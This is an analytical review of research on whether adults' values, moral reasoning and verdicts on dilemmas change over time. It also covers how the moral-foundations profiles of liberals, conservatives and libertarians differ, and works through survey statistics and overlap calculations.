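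The items with the most lasting change were confidence in the leaders of the federal government, confidence in banks, and people's belief that they could find a good job. These are poor evidence of changing values, because people could keep the same standards and answer differently when the things they were judging changed. During the study, Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president, and the financial crisis changed both the banks and the job market.

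Other exceptions are closer to morality. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. So did answers to questions about premarital sex and about whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. The question about children is close to Schwartz's contrast between conformity and self-direction. Changes in habits with outside support, such as attending church or belonging to a party, were more lasting than changes in private opinions. Someone who joins a church makes friends there and has reasons to keep going.

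Young adults sometimes updated more than older people. On political views and on whether most people can be trusted, all evidence of updating disappeared after age 30, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. But only 22 of the 108 items with any updating showed a consistent age difference, and older people updated more on eight of those 22. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that some questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, don't become pressing until later in life.

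*Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) analyzed two panels with more than 22,000 people and found no compelling evidence that stable political opinions are more firmly rooted in people's values than unstable ones. Stable answers to policy questions are therefore weak evidence that the values behind them are stable.

### How error can hide lasting change

Measurement error makes active updating look like settled dispositions. A careless answer doesn't affect the next one, so in the data it looks like a brief departure from a baseline. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that error pulls φ towards .5. The table shows how strong this effect can be when a question has a reliability of .70 in every wave.

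| What people are really doing | Correlation, neighbouring waves | Correlation, waves 1 and 3 | Weight of wave 1 | Weight of wave 2 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, as in the example above | .70 | .70 | .41 | .41 | .50 |
| Updating fast, no error | .80 | .64 | 0 | .80 | 1.00 |
| Updating fast, with error | .56 | .45 | .20 | .45 | .70 |
| Updating slowly, with error | .67 | .63 | .34 | .44 | .56 |

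In the last row, the true correlation between neighbouring waves is .95. Everyone updates and nobody has a fixed baseline, yet φ is only .56, well within the range of most items in the General Social Survey. With as many respondents as the abortion question had, the test would have about a 50% chance of detecting the updating.

Slow updating adds up over a lifetime. If people continue to change at the same pace, a true correlation of .95 over two years falls to .60 over twenty. If dispositions were settled, the true correlation would stay at 1. The two models predict almost the same results for a four-year panel, but they differ greatly on whether people keep the values of their twenties.

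Researchers can also mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. If a change lasts three years and then disappears, a panel with waves two years apart may record it as updating. The Finnish migrants' values moved back towards their starting point, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

### A second test and longer panels

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same 183 items with a method that uses more of the data by fitting all three waves together. The first test only measures how well waves 1 and 2 predict wave 3, so people who give the same answer twice and then a different one contribute almost no information. They analysed each item separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. A settled dispositions model was the better choice in 71 percent of the cases and an active updating model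 in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive.

Of the items measured in all three panels, 69 fit settled dispositions better than updating every time. Only three always fit updating better: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Having a gun at home is a useful check on the method, since a gun normally stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

These results seem to support settled dispositions more strongly, but they share the main weakness of the first test. Each panel still covered only four years, and the method can't separate random error from temporary changes of mind. Analysing the panels separately also leaves fewer people in each analysis, which makes rare changes harder to detect. Vaisey and Kiley warn that attitudes that look settled in one period may change lastingly when circumstances change.

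Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) tested 428 measures from five countries, using six longer panels, some of which had followed people for decades. It added a third model, in which each person starts at their own level and then moves steadily up or down at their own pace. Edelmann and colleagues report that this model fitted best for 297 measures and the settled dispositions model for 112. Active updating did not fit best for any. Lasting change therefore seems to be common when researchers follow people for long enough, though it looks more like gradual drift than a series of unpredictable revisions.

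The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. Answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year, which is partly why three survey waves reveal so little.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much change in adults matters rather than ask whether it happens. Using 609 items from seven surveys, they separated stable differences between people from steady changes within them, leaving out random fluctuation. Change made up 9.4 percent of the two combined for the typical item and no more than 26 percent for any item. In the American data, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other people on more than 80 percent of items. They reach the same general conclusion in a revised version with 610 items, that change is common but explains little.

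A share of 9.4 percent can reflect more change than it seems to. Suppose a panel surveys people many times at regular intervals, and each person drifts up or down at their own constant rate. If the drift is unrelated to people's average position and accounts for 9.4 percent of the systematic differences, their true positions at the start and end correlate at only about .53. The share looks small because people spend most of the panel fairly close to their own average.

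The real correlation is probably higher, because fitting a separate line for each person makes some random fluctuation look like drift. One way to check is to test whether the lines predict answers that weren't used to fit them. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, does this with the British Household Panel Study. Across several questions, allowing for systematic change did little to improve the predictions. This favours settled dispositions, but not decisively, because even real drift may not improve predictions much if each person has only a few noisy answers from which to estimate it.

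Most of this evidence concerns attitudes and habits, but the Dutch panel allows a rough comparison for basic values. Most of the drop in its correlations below 1 appeared within a year and probably reflects error and passing moods, as the settled dispositions model predicts. The further fall over twelve years shows that some people also changed in longer-lasting ways. The true correlation between people's values at 25 and at 65 would be about .5 if the decline continued at the same pace, or about .8 if it had already levelled off by the twelfth year. The panel's correlations over four, six and eight years would help decide between these possibilities by showing whether the decline was already slowing.

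## Moral reasoning and verdicts on particular cases

Someone can hold the same values for decades and still change how they reason from them. Someone who has always cared about honesty might say at 15 that lying is wrong because liars get caught, and at 40 that it is wrong because people can't cooperate without trust. Their verdict on a particular case, such as whether to lie to protect a friend, can change independently of both their values and their reasoning, even from one week to the next. The panel studies of values did not measure reasoning or verdicts, so the evidence on those comes from other studies.

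### Whether reasoning develops after the early twenties

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg set out the first version of his theory of moral stages in his 1958 doctoral dissertation (Crain, *Theories of Development*, 1985). Kohlberg (1968) describes presenting 75 American boys with hypothetical dilemmas. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, not their answers, so two people who both said Heinz should steal the drug could be at different stages.

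At stages 1 and 2, people reason from punishment and their own interests. At stage 3, they want people close to them to see them as good, and at stage 4 they appeal to law and social order. At stage 5, they treat laws as agreements that people may revise to protect rights and welfare, and at stage 6 they appeal to universal principles of justice.

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) reinterviewed boys from this research every three or four years for 20 years, until the oldest were 36. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook chart based on their data, shows stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence and stage 3 rising and then falling. Stage 4 reasoning increased steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 was rare but also became more common with age. Average scores kept rising after 24, where the chart stops, but much more slowly than in adolescence.

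Other studies point to some development in adulthood. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) reports that moral judgement scores rose significantly between 1977 and 1979. Armon and Dawson (1997) covered a much wider range of ages and concluded that moral reasoning can develop well into adult life. But many participants in such studies were at college, where courses train students to take other people's perspectives, so some of the growth may come from education rather than age.

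Changes in an individual's stage are harder to trust than group averages, because random error affects averages less. One study of Kohlberg's interview found a retest correlation of only .44.

The main objection to stage scoring is that it assumes a particular moral view. Kohlberg put impartial justice at the top, so a person who comes to give more weight to loyalty or tradition doesn't score higher for it and may even score lower. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that the scale, which Kohlberg had built from interviews with boys, undervalues care for particular people. This matters because in most of the long panels adults came to care more about conservation values. A person could therefore move towards tradition on Schwartz's questionnaire without any change on Kohlberg's scale.

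To test the order of Kohlberg's stages, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of different stages by moral sophistication. The students' order matched the theory's, which suggests that it reflects more than Kohlberg's personal taste. The result doesn't show that the later stages are morally better, since people can find an argument sophisticated and still think it wrong.

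### Helping a friend or following the rules

Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, studied choices without ranking them as more or less advanced. They used old data on men who entered Harvard in the 1960s and answered the same 16 scenarios in their first and last years. Each scenario set a friend's interests against a rule. In one, the student is supervising an exam and catches a friend cheating. In another, he is a drama critic and a friend has written a bad play. The students rated how obliged they were to help the friend, then said whether they would.

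Over the four years, the correlation was .52 for felt obligation and .53 for decisions, after the researchers corrected for measurement error. Bollich and colleagues call this considerable stability, and a student who favoured friends more than average at 18 was likely to do so at 22. But the same students' agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at .70 and .69 over the same years. The young Italians' basic values correlated at .69 between ages 20 and 24, even without a correction for error. Decisions about friends and rules therefore seem less settled at this age than personality or values.

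Feeling obliged to help a friend and deciding to help him also correlated surprisingly weakly, at about .4 in each year, so many students who felt obliged would still have reported him, and others would have helped without feeling they had to.

Bollich and colleagues reported that the students moved, on average, towards helping the friend, although individuals changed by different amounts. The size of the shift is unclear. The researchers scored decisions from 1 (always following the rule) to 2 (always helping the friend). The first-year average was 1.48, and they estimated the change at .40. If that estimate is in points on the scale, students would have ended up choosing the friend in nearly nine cases out of ten, and the change would be more than twice the standard deviation between students. The estimate probably depends on how the model treats students' starting positions.

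The researchers expected moral decisions to change along with personality. For example, they expected students who became more agreeable to become more willing to help their friends. They found little sign of this. Because they followed only one generation, the shift towards friends could also be a period effect of the 1960s.

### The same dilemma a week later

Four years is long enough for people to really change their minds, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, retested people after only six to eight days. They gave 288 adults, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person or letting that person die would save several others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and someone can press a switch that sends it into a room with one. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do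 it" to "definitely should not do it". In the second session they answered the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make the cases less recognisable.

The correlation between the two sets of answers averaged .66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong thought a correlation alone would be of little use to philosophers, so they also counted two kinds of change. A shift is any change in the rating, and a reversal is a shift that crosses the midpoint, giving the opposite verdict. On the average dilemma, 49 percent of people shifted and 14 percent reversed. Reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale six points long, so they were rarely moves from slightly for to slightly against. More than half the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

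A dilemma can have a low correlation even when few people reverse their verdicts. In one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Only 8 percent of people reversed their verdict on it, the lowest figure of the six, yet its correlation was a below-average .61. Almost everyone probably condemned the surgeon both times, and such agreement between people lowers a correlation, as it may have done among the German activists.

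Sacrificial dilemmas set one moral concern against another, so people might waver over them more than over other moral questions. Rehren (2020) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* by comparing the dilemmas with the agree-or-disagree statements in the MFQ and in the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which covers seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family, returning favours and respecting property. Ranges in the table show the lowest and highest figures across foundations or kinds of cooperation, and the dilemma figures come from the 241 people who answered three times.

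| What people judged | Gap | Correlation | Shifted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, first to second survey | 6–8 days | .67 | 48% | 14% |
| Dilemmas, second to third survey | 6–8 days | .74 | 43% | 12% |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 1 month | .66 to .87 | | |
| MFQ, one sample | 1 month | .46 to .75 | | |
| MFQ, another sample | 2.5 years | .68 to .73 | 44–51% | 13–20% |
| MFQ, same sample a year later | 1 year | .73 to .83 | 34–45% | 10–15% |

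Rehren concludes that verdicts on dilemmas are no less stable than other moral judgements. But people changed their verdicts on dilemmas as much in a week as they changed their answers to MFQ statements in two and a half years. Either verdicts on dilemmas are less stable, or most changes are temporary and show up within days, so the time between tests hardly matters. The MFQ results favour the second explanation, since the correlations after a month, including those from the earlier 37-day retest, were no higher overall than those after two and a half years.

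The correlations over 2.5 years were twice as high as the Australian twins' retest correlation of .33, though the later sample had only 127 people. This makes it more likely that much of the twins' apparent change was due to the ten-question survey they took.

### Explanations that failed

Most people who reversed a verdict did so on only one or two dilemmas, so the reversals did not come mainly from a few erratic people. If they had, everyone else's verdicts could still be firm. Nor had people simply become more confident the second time. Greater confidence should push answers towards the ends of the scale, but only 45 percent of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint went in that direction, and greater confidence couldn't explain a reversal in any case.

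Changes of verdict would be less worrying if people had found good reasons for them on reflection. But only about 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the shifts and reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking predicted changes weakly or not at all.

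The third survey provides better evidence. A change that rests on reasons should usually last, but people who shifted between the first two surveys were more likely than others to shift again, though this alone might only mean that some people keep finding new reasons. Rehren's earlier analysis provides stronger evidence because it found that the second change tended to undo the first, with a regression coefficient of −.39. The coefficient would be about 0 if every change lasted, and about −.5 if everyone varied randomly around a fixed leaning. Assuming equally noisy answers in all three surveys, nearly four fifths of the variation in the changes was temporary. For the MFQ statements, where the surveys were years apart, the coefficient was −.32, so more of the change may have lasted.

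So the pattern of verdicts is largely what the settled dispositions model predicts. No one knows why a person's verdicts change from week to week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, mood and other people's opinions as possible causes, but tested none of them. Some of the change must also come from careless answering, although they excluded everyone who failed an attention check.

They argue that the instability is a problem for moral philosophy, which often tests theories against verdicts on cases like these. Two opposite verdicts on the same act can't both be right, and if they differ only in the day they were given, there is no obvious reason to trust either. Some philosophers reply that they could accept judgements that are wrong a fifth of the time. Psychologists face a more practical problem, because a researcher who uses a single dilemma to decide who is a utilitarian will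 classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

### Opinions that people regard as moral

People tend to hold on more firmly to opinions that they see as based on their moral beliefs. Luttrell and Togans (2020) asked 1,395 people for their attitudes to 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control, Donald Trump and same-sex marriage, and how far each attitude rested on their moral beliefs. They asked for the same people's attitudes again between two days and two months later. Among those who saw a strong moral basis for their attitude (one standard deviation above average), people whose first answers differed by one point differed by an average of .85 points the second time. Among those who saw little moral basis, the average was .73 points.

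The effect is small, but it held up when Luttrell and Togans controlled for how certain people were. The same person's more moralised attitudes were also the more stable ones, so the effect isn't just due to some people moralising more and changing their minds less. Stability depended on whether the individual saw the issue as moral, not on whether most people did. For a few topics, including coffee and recycling, more moralised attitudes were less stable.

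The pattern may not hold outside surveys. Carnegie Mellon University describes research on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in which people who used moral language were more likely to change their position later. Only tweets about care and loyalty were associated with more stable views. Both findings could be true, because using moral words in a public argument is different from privately believing that one's opinion rests on morality. Neither finding covers a period comparable to the years between 25 and 45.

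### How steady values produce unsteady verdicts

A person's verdict on a case can change even when their values don't. Suppose a man cares about saving lives and about not killing, and the two nearly balance in the gas dilemma. Each day, his mood and attention shift his preference slightly one way or the other. If his lasting preference for pressing the switch is a fifth as large as the standard deviation of these daily influences, he will choose to press it about 58 percent of the time, and his answers on any two days will differ about 49 percent of the time. If the preference is twice as large as the standard deviation, his answers will differ about 4 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to other close calls, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

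People's average answers over many cases are more stable than their answers to a single case. In a hypothetical example, 30 percent of the variation in people's answers to a dilemma comes from a general willingness to sacrifice one person for several, 36 percent from a lasting reaction to that particular case, and 34 percent from influences that differ by the day and by the case. Answers to one dilemma would then correlate at .66 from week to week, but average answers to six dilemmas would correlate at .86, because the temporary influences partly cancel out.

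Real averages may be less steady than that. Helzer and colleagues (2017) averaged yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas and found a correlation of only .66 between averages taken at least eight days apart. Yes-or-no answers record less detail than a seven-point scale, and averaging would not remove the effect of a bad mood that shifted every answer on the same day. Still, a questionnaire that averages several general statements has a clear advantage over a single hard case. To find out whether someone's willingness to sacrifice one person for several has changed since she was 25, researchers would need her verdicts on many cases at both ages. The 16 scenarios that the Harvard students answered twice come closest, but the two sets of answers span only four years.

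## The moral profiles of liberals, conservatives and libertarians

Average answers to several general statements are steadier than verdicts on single hard cases, and psychologists have often used such averages to compare people with different politics. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek did this in four studies. In the first three, people rated how relevant concerns such as violence or loyalty were to right and wrong, judged moral statements and scenarios, and reacted to taboo trade-offs, in which someone gives up something sacred in return for something else. In the fourth, the researchers counted words related to each foundation in religious sermons.

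In all four studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. The sermons are useful evidence because the way people answer questionnaires can't explain the pattern there.

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reports average MFQ scores for 64,109 liberals and 13,537 conservatives who visited YourMorals, the research website that Haidt and his colleagues run. On a scale from 0 to 5, conservatives averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 on every foundation. Liberals averaged about 3.7 on care and 3.8 on fairness, but only 2.1 on loyalty and authority and 1.4 on purity.

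Conservatives' moral profile could be even on average but uneven in individuals, since some could care mostly about purity and others mostly about harm. Turner-Zwinkels, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatives moral foundations are more densely connected than liberals’ moral foundations*, examined how individual moral beliefs go together in three datasets from the United States and New Zealand. Liberals' individualizing and binding concerns were more separate than conservatives' were. The researchers expected this difference to be larger among educated people but found only weak support for that.

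### How far liberals and conservatives overlap

Two groups can have clearly different averages while many of their members have similar scores. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the share of the two curves that coincides is:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. A gap of 0.5 leaves an overlap of about 80 percent, a gap of 1 leaves 62 percent, and a gap of 2 leaves 32 percent.

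*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined 89 samples to estimate the size of the political differences, including 192,870 people from the YourMorals website and 33,804 from other sources. The basic pattern held up, but the YourMorals figures appeared inflated. *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) reports that the differences were about twice as large on YourMorals as in the independent samples.

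*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) pooled 46 studies with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The table compares its results with those of American visitors to YourMorals. The website gaps are approximate because they are calculated from published averages and from spreads inferred from other comparisons in the website study. For the pooled studies, the gap between people one standard deviation to the political left of the average and people one standard deviation to the right is 2r/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation with conservatism.

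| Foundation | Higher among | Gap, YourMorals (US) | Overlap | Correlation, outside the US | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | 0.8 | 69% | −.15 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Fairness | Liberals | 1.0 | 62% | −.24 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | 1.2 | 55% | .28 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Authority | Conservatives | 1.5 | 45% | .39 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Purity | Conservatives | 1.6 | 42% | .36 | 0.8 | 69% |

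The gaps outside the US are about half as large. This may be partly due to country, since Kivikangas and colleagues found larger gaps in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they compared. But some of Castilla-Estévez's samples also came from YourMorals. In his models, which adjusted for other features of the samples, correlations from the website were higher by .12 for loyalty, .17 for authority and .14 for purity. Without those samples, the pooled gaps for the binding foundations would probably be even smaller.

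People who seek out a website about morality tend to be interested in politics, and that interest seems to matter a great deal to how much liberals and conservatives differ. Kivikangas writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that liberals and conservatives who care less about politics are more alike. Among Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics, the two groups did not differ at all on the moral foundations. Sex matters too, at least for care. Young reports that conservative women valued care about as much as liberal women did, so the overall gap came from conservative men.

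Neither review shows how the MFQ-2 would change these figures. Castilla-Estévez searched for studies up to 2020, before the MFQ-2 existed, and recommends repeating the analysis with it. Fairness is the foundation most likely to give a different result. In *The Largest Study Ever of Libertarian Psychology*, Haidt says the old questionnaire measures fairness mostly as equality, so it may have missed concern for proportionality among people who dislike redistribution.

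### What libertarians score on the foundations

Most political surveys ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, which has no obvious position for American libertarians, who typically want the government to stay out of both markets and private life. Visitors to YourMorals can choose "libertarian" as a label, and 11,994 of its 157,804 American visitors did so between June 2007 and January 2011. Iyer and colleagues compared them with 97,021 liberals and 21,278 conservatives on 16 measures, although most visitors took only one or two surveys.

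On economic issues, libertarians rated themselves slightly more conservative than conservatives did. On social issues, they were much closer to liberals. For instance, 69 percent supported same-sex marriage, compared with 92 percent of liberals and 21 percent of conservatives.

The researchers predicted that libertarians would value liberty more than other groups do and care less about other moral concerns. Because the MFQ has no liberty scale, they wrote 11 questions in the same style and gave them to a smaller sample that included 525 libertarians. The answers formed two scales. Economic liberty covers government and property, including whether people who do well in business are entitled to use their money however they like. Lifestyle liberty covers people's freedom to do what they want as long as they respect the equal freedom of others.

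In the table, a negative gap means that libertarians scored lower than the other group, and the figure in brackets is the overlap.

| Scale (0 to 5) | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap from liberals | Gap from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 | −1.15 (57%) | −0.34 (87%) |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 | −0.96 (63%) | 0.08 (97%) |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 0.13 (95%) | −1.05 (60%) |
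| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 | 0.06 (98%) | −1.42 (48%) |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 | −0.02 (99%) | −1.57 (43%) |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 | 0.81 (69%) | 1.19 (55%) |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 | 2.56 (20%) | 0.52 (79%) |

Iyer and colleagues conclude that libertarians score relatively low on all five foundations. Libertarians had the lowest score on care, but they were level with conservatives on fairness, and level with liberals or slightly above them on the binding foundations. Their scores are low overall because on each foundation they are close to whichever of the other two groups scores lower.

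Libertarians rank the moral foundations in the same order as liberals, with fairness first, followed by care, loyalty, authority and purity. The difference between their highest and lowest foundations is smaller than it is for liberals.

Libertarians' scores on Schwartz's values show a similar mixture. They were close to liberals on conformity, security and tradition, all of which conservatives rated much higher. They were close to conservatives on universalism and scored 1.06 standard deviations below liberals. All three groups rated self-direction above the other values, but libertarians rated it highest, 0.27 standard deviations above liberals and 0.61 above conservatives.

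Libertarians also rated benevolence lower than liberals did (by 0.62 standard deviations) and lower than conservatives did (by 0.50). Part of this gap reflects libertarians' lower ratings in general. The gap with conservatives shrinks by about half, and the gap with liberals by about a quarter, when benevolence is measured against each group's average rating across all ten values. Benevolence still ranks third among libertarians, as it does among liberals.

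### Reasoning, feeling and ties to other people

Iyer and colleagues also predicted that libertarians would rely less on emotion and more on reasoning. One questionnaire measured empathizing, the drive to identify other people's emotions and respond to them, and systemizing, the drive to work out the rules that govern a system. Libertarians scored lowest on empathizing (0.76 standard deviations below liberals and 0.38 below conservatives) and highest on systemizing (0.49 above liberals and 0.31 above conservatives).

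The researchers emphasise that only libertarians scored higher on systemizing than on empathizing. That comparison is weak evidence because the two scores come from different questions. Easier systemizing questions would have raised everyone's systemizing score and could have made other groups score higher on systemizing than on empathizing too. Differences between groups on the same scale are better evidence.

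Libertarians also reported less sympathy for people in trouble than liberals (0.91 standard deviations lower) and conservatives (0.44 lower). But they scored highest of the three groups on reactance, an emotional resistance to restrictions and other people's advice. On three short logic problems with tempting wrong answers, they averaged 2.06 correct, compared with 1.73 for liberals and 1.57 for conservatives.

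In six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, libertarians were more willing to make the sacrifice than liberals, by 0.23 standard deviations, and conservatives, by 0.41. Their responses still overlapped by about 91 percent with those of liberals and 84 percent with those of conservatives. On average, libertarians approved of hitting a switch to divert a trolley but rejected pushing a stranger in front of it, so how the person died mattered to them. Iyer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of unemotional, calculating judgement, but people who find the killing less upsetting may approve of it without reasoning more carefully than those who refuse.

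The third prediction was that libertarians would be more individualistic. They were, but the size of the difference depends on whom they were asked about:

| How attached people feel to | Gap from liberals | Gap from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Family | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| Friends | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Romantic partner | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| People in general | −0.78 | −0.28 |
| Their community | −0.36 | −0.55 |
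| Their country | −0.09 | −0.85 |
| People all over the world | −0.84 | 0.06 |

The largest gaps concern strangers and nations. The differences in love for family, friends and partners are small, and libertarians did not differ significantly from liberals in love for family or from conservatives in love for friends. A gap of 0.30 leaves an overlap of 88 percent, so these results give little support to the idea that libertarians lack close relationships.

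### Less moral, or missing from the questionnaire

Libertarians' low scores on all five foundations don't show that they are less moral. The average of the five scores is 2.3 for libertarians, 2.6 for liberals and 3.1 for conservatives, but it can't measure how moral anyone is because it depends on which concerns the questionnaire's designers included. Liberals average clearly lower than conservatives mainly because three of the five foundations concern the group and only two concern individuals. A questionnaire with three scales for individual welfare and two for the group could reverse the order.

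Iyer and colleagues argue instead that the questionnaire leaves out what libertarians care about most. Libertarians' high scores on both kinds of liberty support this. The lifestyle statements are more convincing evidence because they are about freedom for everybody, not just the person answering. The lifestyle scale had only three questions and an internal consistency of .60, so random error probably made the differences look smaller than they are. Correcting for this error would raise the gap between libertarians and liberals from 0.81 to about 1.05 standard deviations.

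Economic liberty is a less clear case. People who think government should leave business alone are likely to call themselves libertarians for that reason, so a very large gap on such statements partly reflects how people chose the label. The researchers also analysed which measures went together among 374 people who had taken most of them. Economic liberty was linked positively to a cluster of liberty values (.57 on a scale from −1 to 1) and slightly more strongly, but negatively, to a cluster of concerns for other people's welfare (−.62). Lifestyle liberty was linked mainly to the liberty cluster (.76). Agreement with the economic statements may therefore reflect both a commitment to freedom and less concern about people who do badly in a free market.

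Adding liberty to the questionnaire also doesn't raise anyone's care score. Libertarians scored lower than the other groups on three different measures: care, benevolence and sympathy. They also considered traits such as kindness and honesty less important to who they are, although only 77 libertarians answered that survey. The evidence fits both readings combined, with libertarians having a moral concern that the MFQ misses and also reporting less concern for other people's suffering.

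*How Unique is Libertarian Morality?*, an article on a libertarian website, offers another explanation for the low scores. YourMorals asks visitors for their political label when they register, before they answer any moral questions. The article argues that libertarians then read questions about duty as questions about what the state may enforce. Many would say a passer-by has no duty to save a drowning baby, because they don't think the law should compel a rescue, but most of them would still save the child.

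This could well lower libertarians' scores on questions about moral obligations. It is a weaker explanation for their answers to statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me", which mention neither duties nor laws. But those answers are also self-descriptions, and people who pride themselves on being rational may play down their tender feelings. Researchers could test the objection by asking a random half of participants about their politics only at the end. To find out whether libertarians treat others worse, they would have to observe behavior, which none of the 16 measures did.

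### Volunteers, labels and the sex ratio

The libertarians in the study were volunteers, mostly white and well educated. Iyer and colleagues checked whether the results depended on how people found the website. The gap in care between libertarians and liberals was similar among visitors who came through search engines (−1.07), the *New York Times* (−1.18), the science website Edge (−1.15) or by typing in the address (−1.00). The result therefore did not come from one unusual group of readers, but all four groups chose to take surveys about morality. If self-selection doubled the gap between libertarians and liberals, as it seems to have done for liberals and conservatives, the true gap in care would be just under 0.6 and the overlap about 77 percent rather than 57.

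Sex is a more obvious problem, because 80 percent of the libertarians were men, compared with 51 percent of liberals and 63 percent of conservatives. Men and women differ on average on many of these measures, whatever their politics. The researchers therefore also compared the political groups within each sex. The table shows how much libertarians differed from liberals.

| Measure | Everyone | Men | Women |
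|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −1.15 | −1.07 | −0.94 |
| Economic liberty | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.40 |
| Sympathy for people in trouble | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.76 |
| Empathizing | −0.76 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Systemizing | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Willingness to sacrifice one person | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Sensitivity to disgust | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

The differences in care and liberty barely depend on the sex ratio. The difference in empathizing shrinks when sex is taken into account but is still substantial. On the dilemmas, the gap between libertarians and liberals is no longer statistically significant within either sex, so much of it probably arose because more of the libertarians were men. The gap between libertarians and conservatives on the dilemmas remains, at 0.35 among men and 0.38 among women.

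People may call themselves libertarians without sharing the typical libertarian profile. Iyer and colleagues sorted 3,094 people into three groups using only their scores on the five foundations and the two kinds of liberty. One group scored very high on liberty and low on all five foundations, and 60 percent of its members called themselves libertarians. The researchers take this as support for a distinct libertarian profile.

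The percentages imply that about 420 of the people sorted were libertarians, and that only half of them fell into the libertarian-looking group. About 29 percent fell into the mostly liberal group, and 21 percent into the group with the most conservatives. By comparison, about 89 percent of liberals and 77 percent of conservatives fell into the group that matched their label. The average libertarian profile is therefore a poor guide to what a particular libertarian cares about.

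### Liberty after 2012 and other questionnaires

According to Castilla-Estévez, Haidt added liberty to moral foundations theory in 2012, but it never became part of the MFQ, and Atari and colleagues dropped it from the model in 2023. The MFQ-2, like the MFQ, therefore has no liberty scale with which to describe libertarians.

Its proportionality scale might capture some of what libertarians care about, but they probably wouldn't score highest on it. In a reply to a reader of his 2012 summary, Haidt wrote that in the YourMorals data conservatives were the most concerned about free riders, liberals the least, and libertarians in between. People who want rewards to match contributions usually object to free riding, so conservatives may well score highest on proportionality too.

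Respect for other people's property, one of the seven domains in the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, seems to suit libertarians better. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 518 Americans, 552 Danes and about 350 students in the Netherlands. They expected people who value property rights more to be more conservative, partly because such people should want lower taxes.

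| Moral domain | Correlation with social conservatism | Correlation with economic conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | .58 | .25 |
| Heroism | .49 | .16 |
| Family | .45 | .14 |
| Reciprocity | .29 | .04 |
| Group loyalty | .18 | .00 |
| Property | .07 | .08 |
| Fairness | −.16 | −.58 |

Respect for property was almost unrelated to politics. The correlation of .08 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations and an overlap of 94 percent. People on the left and right seem to agree that stealing is wrong but disagree about whether taxing the rich resembles stealing. This suggests that the very large gap on economic liberty came mostly from statements about business and government, and that questions about respecting a neighbour's belongings would have shown a much smaller one.

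The study's statistical models fit the answers poorly, and some of its political scales were unreliable. Of the seven predicted links with conservatism, only the one for deference passed the researchers' main test, and it failed a further test among 1,337 Reddit users. The study also had no separate group of libertarians. Many libertarians are economically conservative and socially liberal, so correlations with each kind of conservatism can't show how libertarians score on property or any other moral value.

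These studies also do not show whether libertarians keep their moral profile as they age, because Iyer and colleagues compared groups and did not track individuals over time. Following people by their label would also be difficult because, as the researchers point out, the meaning of "libertarian" can change. Someone could stop calling themselves a libertarian at 40 and still value liberty as much as before.

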